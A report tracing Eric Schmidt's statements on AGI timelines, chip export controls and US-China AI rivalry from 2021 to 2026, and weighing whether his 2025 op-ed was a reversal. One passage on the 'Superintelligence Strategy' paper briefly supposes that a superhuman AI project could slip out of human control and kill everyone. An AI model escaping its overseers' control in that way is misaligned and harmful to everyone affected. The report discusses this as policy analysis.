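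Unlike Ding, Sheehan thinks China has spread technology very well for the past 20 years, but he doubts that AI+ will repeat the success of Internet+. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and private investors remember how harshly the state treated technology companies between 2018 and 2023. AI is also harder to adopt. A restaurant could join a delivery app with little trouble, but fitting a language model into a company's operations takes skilled engineers and a lot of patience. On balance Sheehan leans toward pessimism, though he gives some reasons for optimism: the richest cities still have money, China's robot makers work close to the factories that buy from them, and the directive gives officials political cover for experiments that fail.

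The United States also leads in some practical uses of AI. Chan noted that people in the industry widely regard Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology, the kind of physical application that Schmidt and Xu associated with China. The evidence supports a Chinese lead in robot installations and probably in how many employees use AI at work, but it doesn't yet show that China gets more economic value from AI, which was Schmidt and Xu's ultimate concern.

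### Whether the pursuit of AGI holds back everyday use

Other writers made the same diagnosis as Schmidt and Xu around the same time. On 30 July 2025, three weeks before the op-ed, a CNAS (2025) commentary praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan and complained that the country lacked thoughtful deployment strategies. In late September, Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarized an article by two analysts, which Semafor said had appeared in Foreign Policy. That article, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which Eric Vandenbroeck reposted on his website, urged Washington to train public employees in AI, modernize the government's data systems and buy more AI tools.

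The two analysts did not think the United States had to choose, however. They wrote that some of the best policies for AI leadership today would also "hasten the arrival of more advanced systems," and gave investment in research and the power supply as examples. CSET reported that Chinese scientists see no contradiction between practical AI and AGI either. Better models make more applications possible, and applications bring in revenue and data that help developers build better models.

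Frontier research and practical work can still compete for resources. According to Observatorio Global's *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan warned in March 2026 that excessive spending on computing could crowd out other technologies. But it is hard to find evidence that this holds back American adoption. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* cited industry surveys in which 88% of companies' AI pilots never reached production, and attributed failures to difficult integration and to tools that didn't suit the problem. The writer Sebastian Mallaby similarly argued in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that having the best model on a laboratory's server is not enough, because armies, governments and companies all find it hard to put a model to use. These obstacles lie mostly with the customers, so they would remain even if American laboratories stopped pursuing AGI.

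Froman suggested that AI in the United States took the form of consumer apps and business software because those offered near-term profits. Most of the top American models are available only to paying customers, and Chan thought this had made their owners far more successful at earning revenue. Many Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. They are also spreading within American companies. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

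The gap between the two countries' models bears on the same question. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models lagged by "several months or more." Froman had earlier cited an estimate of three to six months by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, but cautioned that nobody could be certain. In December 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap in what each side can build may be wider.

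Even so, China has pushed applications and stayed within months of the public frontier with a small share of the world's computing power, which suggests that the two goals conflict less than the op-ed implied. China has kept up partly because its laboratories can learn from American ones. Chan described large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, although he thought it could not account for all of China's progress. China can concentrate on applications partly because American companies are paying to advance the frontier. If those companies had cut their frontier spending in 2025, both countries might now have weaker models to use.

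### Public opinion

Schmidt and Xu thought the obsession with AGI was also alienating the American public. Polls do show that Americans are uneasy about AI. Tristan Harris, host of the Center for Humane Technology podcast, cited a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a Reuters poll in which 71% feared that it would cause permanent job losses.

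The evidence on China is thinner. Sheehan said on the podcast that claims about the contrast in mood tend to rest on "anecdotes and vibes," and he questioned how good the surveys were. He did think there was a difference, and he attributed it to what people in each country have experienced since about 1980. As computers and the internet spread, many Chinese people saw their incomes grow by a factor of 10 or even 20, while Americans came to associate the same technologies with lost jobs, misinformation and harm to children. If he is right, American pessimism long predates the talk of superintelligence, and a change of emphasis in Silicon Valley would do little to reduce it.

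Chinese optimism may also be weaker than it looks, especially about jobs. A government adviser told Xu that taxi drivers in Wuhan welcomed self-driving cars because the drivers would work fewer hours. But Sheehan's essay on AI+ mentions a spate of protests there by drivers angry about Baidu's robotaxis. In early 2024, Chinese policy scholars in a dialogue he ran ranked unemployment second to last among about eight AI risks. By August 2025, the State Council had included a sentence on employment risks in the AI+ directive. A news roundup by CNAS (2026) that September included an article titled "China Wants A.I. To Flourish, but Not at the Expense of Jobs."

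In November 2026 Schmidt gave another explanation for American attitudes, saying that the AI industry markets its benefits badly. TechRadar published a reply. Schmidt was easier on the industry here than in the op-ed, because he criticized the companies' message, whereas he and Xu had criticized their priorities. Neither explanation addresses the strongest fear in the polls, that AI will eliminate jobs for good. People who expect this have understood what several AI companies say they are trying to build, and better advertising would not give them a reason to welcome it.

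## Evidence from Schmidt's own statements, 2021 to 2026

Schmidt's other statements show that he became more cautious about AGI's arrival. But he had opposed a crash program to build superintelligence months before the op-ed, and he continued to treat AGI as a prize afterwards. Some readers took the op-ed as a change of mind because he had spent years urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and a month earlier he was still telling audiences that superintelligence would arrive within a decade.

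### The commission and the case for chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, recommended in its March 2021 final report that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. As chair, Schmidt wrote in *The AI Revolution and Strategic Competition with China* that China was using AI to usher in a new form of authoritarianism, and that democracies had to unite to defend their values and strategic interests. At this stage, winning seems to have meant that democracies would decide how the world used AI.

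Some observers questioned his motives. Fortune (2020) suggested that Schmidt and some politicians were stoking fears of Chinese dominance to win more federal money for AI, and noted his huge holding in Google's parent company. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019, while he chaired the commission, and counted it among his ties to Chinese AI. These interests don't explain his position very well because they conflict: Google might gain from alarm about China, while a Chinese investment would suffer from it.

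His influence is easier to document. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) quoted Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council as saying Schmidt had "wielded a ton of influence" over technology policy toward China through the commission, public events and personal relationships. Farrell went further in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, saying there was an excellent case for calling Schmidt the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early 21st century.

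Farrell also explained how AGI came to justify the chip controls, citing interviews with former Biden administration officials that Graham Webster had published in WIRED. Some officials had thought that AGI or a self-improving system might be near, and they accepted lost exports and worse relations with China to stop China from building it first. But if AGI was decades away, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and the United States would have given up sales and leverage for little benefit.

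By November 2024 Schmidt had doubts about the controls. Mao and Patel's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* reported a talk at Harvard in which he said the limits on hardware had "worked for a while" but that Chinese firms now seemed to have enough chips. He said AGI could provide "AI scientists" who worked far faster than human ones, so the first country to build it would have "a very, very profound advantage," and even a lead of a few months could grow. He also wanted the United States and China to agree to keep AI from controlling weapons.

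### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Schmidt published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In the paper, they opposed a congressional commission's 2024 proposal that the government fund superhuman AI through an effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

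According to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, they objected that such a project assumes rivals will not respond. If the United States openly tried to build a superweapon, China would face either permanent inferiority or, if the Americans lost control, a catastrophe that killed everyone. It would have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded. An effort to secure American dominance could therefore provoke the conflict it was meant to keep rivals from winning.

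*Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would be discouraged from aggressive bids for dominance through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage their projects. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM threatens to act before its rival has finished. It therefore needs to know that the project exists, judge how far along it is and be able to damage it. That may be feasible when progress requires enormous data centers. It would be harder if most of the gains came from better algorithms, which was how Kaplan described recent progress in December 2026.

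"Superintelligence Strategy" called for the United States to keep competing, alongside deterrence and nonproliferation. It proposed broadly distributed research and cooperation across governments, companies and universities instead of the state-led sprint that the congressional commission had wanted.

Both the paper and the op-ed advise against a single-minded push for superhuman AI, but for nearly opposite reasons. The paper takes superintelligence seriously enough to suggest that states might attack one another's projects to prevent it. In August, Schmidt and Xu complained that companies were fixated on something that science had no clear path to building, a doubt that would give governments who shared it little reason to risk war over such projects.

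### Forecasts of AGI

Schmidt made his boldest predictions in the spring of 2025. Benzinga reported that by April he had told a summit on AI and biotechnology that AI would replace most programmers within 12 months. The op-ed, published four months into that period, put AI at the level of a junior developer. Schmidt also said that AGI would arrive within three to five years. Music Business Worldwide's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* quoted his definition of AGI as a system "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician." This standard is much higher than Xu's human-level one, which may help explain why the op-ed did not distinguish AGI from superhuman AI.

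Schmidt's *Wall Street Journal* essay, "AI Could Usher In a New Renaissance," appeared "just a few months" before the op-ed, according to Farrell. In it he wrote that systems as capable as the world's top scientists were coming soon, "likely by the end of the decade." He also imagined systems that could train themselves on data they had generated, needing only electricity to improve. The order matters in judging whether Schmidt reversed his view, because if the essay had come after the op-ed, the op-ed would look like a brief departure from a settled view.

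In July 2025, about a month before the op-ed, Schmidt said at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, that many people building AI expected it to transform the world in about three years. He called this belief the San Francisco Consensus, but his own estimate was about six years. Both figures appear in redasadki.me's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025) and in the organizer's description, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*. Schmidt thought superintelligence would follow within a decade, and described it as a system that can prove something we know to be true by a proof that no human can understand.

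An interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund in October 2026 gives a later figure. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026), experts expect AGI in 5 to 10 years. It is unclear from the summary whether Schmidt agreed with them, so the last row of this table is weaker evidence of his own view than the other rows.

| When Schmidt gave the forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
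|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| A few months before the op-ed | AI equal to the top scientists | By about 2030 |
| July 2025 | Transformation of the world in about six years | About 2031 |
| July 2025 | Superintelligence within a decade | By 2035 |
| October 2026 | AGI in 5 to 10 years, citing experts | 2031 to 2036 |

If the last figure reflects his view, Schmidt moved his expected date for AGI later during 18 months in which models improved quickly. In the same interview, by Internetua's account, he said AI could not yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data, so that a model that had read every mathematical paper up to 1902, for example, could not discover general relativity. He expected the real breakthrough when systems could apply a pattern from one field in another, such as using fluid dynamics to design batteries. He also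 acknowledged that AI had solved ten high-level mathematical problems in the previous month. These remarks suggest that the doubts in the op-ed were not a passing reaction to GPT-5.

The op-ed does not strictly contradict the earlier forecasts, since AGI could arrive soon even if the path to it is unclear. But the *Journal* essay, unlike the op-ed, would have left readers expecting AGI soon.

The obstacle Schmidt emphasized also changed. In July 2025 he told audiences that the biggest challenge for superintelligence would be finding enough electricity, as Fortune (2025) reported. He raised power shortages again in December and at the Abundance Summit in March 2026, where he put the shortfall for American data centers at 92 gigawatts, according to The Singju Post. A shortage of electricity is an argument for building power stations and data centers faster, while the op-ed's main obstacle,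 a gap in scientific understanding, is a reason to doubt that building them will be enough.

### China after the op-ed

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Schmidt said China was taking a different course from the one he had thought. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reported his view that American restrictions on chip exports had slowed China's AGI ambitions while its companies excelled at practical applications. His view implies that the restrictions partly caused China's focus on applications, which the op-ed had presented as a lesson for Americans. He also warned, according to *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*, that most of the world would choose China's open models over America's closed ones.

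Schmidt already had that worry in January 2025, when he urged the United States in the *Washington Post* to invest in open-source AI in response to DeepSeek. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) reported his remarks at an AI exposition in Washington in May 2026. He said he liked America having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open-source AI, because neither the United States nor anyone else could control it.

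*How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt's December 2025 essay in *Time*, is the fullest statement of his position after the op-ed. He described several overlapping contests, in which American laboratories were pursuing AGI, China was pursuing adoption, Europe was trying to lead through regulation, Gulf states were building data centers, and developers everywhere were divided over open and closed models. The greatest risk, he wrote, was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era." He argued that the United States could remain the leader in 2026 only by competing in all of these contests. He said it should fix its energy bottlenecks, train workers, get powerful models to small and midsize businesses and recover its lead in open-source AI.

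The *Time* essay contains most of the op-ed's practical advice without its skepticism. Schmidt called the stakes of AGI immense, said it could shift the global balance of power, and wanted the United States to consolidate its advantage at the frontier. Unlike in the op-ed, he did not suggest that this effort was hindering adoption.

Schmidt has been inconsistent about which country is ahead. In October 2023 he told a Harvard audience that the United States led, and 13 months later he told another that it was falling behind, according to Mao and Patel. At Harvard again in December 2025, he warned that a funding shortage might make China fall behind (covered by Chang in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*). In May 2026 he recalled that a year earlier he had put China one to two years behind, and said the gap had since shrunk to less than six months. That recollection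 is hard to reconcile with his warning in November 2024. He may have been comparing different things each time, such as chips, electricity, money or the best available model, but his remarks are a poor measure of China's progress.

By October 2026, Schmidt put the gap between American and Chinese AI at about six months. 中国日报 (China Daily)'s *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reported this from the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, along with his statements that the contest was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to emphasize friendly remarks, but these remarks are consistent with what he said in Shanghai in July 2025 and with his call at Harvard for an agreement on weapons.

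### Schmidt's views and Xu's

Xu co-wrote only part of this record. She and Schmidt wrote the May 2025 essay on China's rise, which also appeared as *Bitter Truth* and covered the spread of Chinese open models. They also wrote the August op-ed. *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom*, a July 2026 post on the blog Chief Organizer, discussed a third piece by the pair, in which they tried to balance AI's promise against the risks of unemployment and social unrest. They wrote fairly favorably there about Chinese restraint, with examples including a halt to new licenses for autonomous vehicles and court rulings that protected workers from dismissal.

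Schmidt has forecast AGI within three to six years, claimed that a few months' lead could matter, and called in the *Time* essay for competing on every front. He shares the deterrence proposal with Hendrycks and Wang. Xu's published work with him therefore gives no reason to attribute any of these views to her.

Schmidt's tone on jobs also differed when he spoke without Xu. According to Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, Schmidt guessed in the October 2026 interview that a company of 10,000 people had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need," and advised employers to find a legal and humane way to move them out. Three months earlier, he and Xu had been writing about the danger of mass unemployment. The two views are compatible, but they give very different impressions of what he wants companies to do.

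The October 2026 interview is evidence against the idea that the op-ed's skepticism came from Xu, because Schmidt raised doubts of his own about what AI could discover. Schmidt also put his name to the essay, and Xu works in his private office. We can say only that he was more cautious about AGI in the op-ed than in his other statements from 2025.

Money doesn't explain the op-ed well either. Fore reported that Schmidt owned roughly 1% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company went public at its target value. If he already held the stake in August 2025, he was questioning a pursuit that made his own investment valuable. The stake gives more reason for caution about later statements that Internetua attributed to him, in which he praised Anthropic's growth and insisted that the AI boom was not a bubble.

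### Whether the op-ed was a reversal

Farrell read the op-ed as a retreat. He argued that if AGI was not close, much of the reason for the Washington consensus disappeared, and that Schmidt "seems to be coming to" that conclusion. The contrast with the *Journal* essay and the later date in the October 2026 interview both support his reading. In May 2026 Schmidt also said the chip policy had seemed to have some effect but was starting to fail.

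But Schmidt had been saying something similar about chips since November 2024, when he was most insistent on being first to AGI. His doubts about the controls came before his doubts about AGI and did not depend on them. The *Time* essay is a bigger problem for Farrell's reading. Four months after the op-ed, Schmidt had backed away from confident dates and from an exclusive focus on the frontier, but he still thought AGI could change the balance of power, which was why the frontier mattered to Washington.

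The podcast This Machine Kills was less charitable and said that Schmidt held three incompatible positions at once. His 2025 statements do include three that seem to conflict: AGI is coming within a few years and will be decisive, a race to build it could lead to war, and Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over it. The first two are compatible, because countries would fight over AGI only if it were powerful. The warning about war and the criticism of Silicon Valley lead to some of the same advice. The first and third do conflict, since a technology that could decide the balance of power by 2030 would deserve something close to an obsession. Schmidt published both within a few months and did not explain in the op-ed what had changed.

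His statements best fit a third reading, in which the rivalry with China stayed constant while the competition spread to more areas. In 2021 he was concerned with chips and democratic values. He added AGI by 2024, open models in January 2025, everyday use in August and nearly everything in December. By March 2026 he was also talking about an urgent race with China's robotics industry, according to The Singju Post. The op-ed's warning that America could fall behind and the Harvard talk both fit this sequence, despite their different views of AGI.

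One weakness of this third reading is that almost any statement about China could count as one more front, so it is hard to find evidence against it. It also does little to explain why, in August 2025, Schmidt stopped giving a date for AGI, which Farrell's account does explain. Schmidt's remarks from October 2026 fit the reading least well, because he said that China was not an enemy and that both countries could gain. Even then, he predicted that most of the world would end up using Chinese models, an outcome he had called a major geopolitical issue for the United States a year earlier. The op-ed was therefore a partial reversal about AGI, but consistent with his long-held view that the United States has to compete with China.
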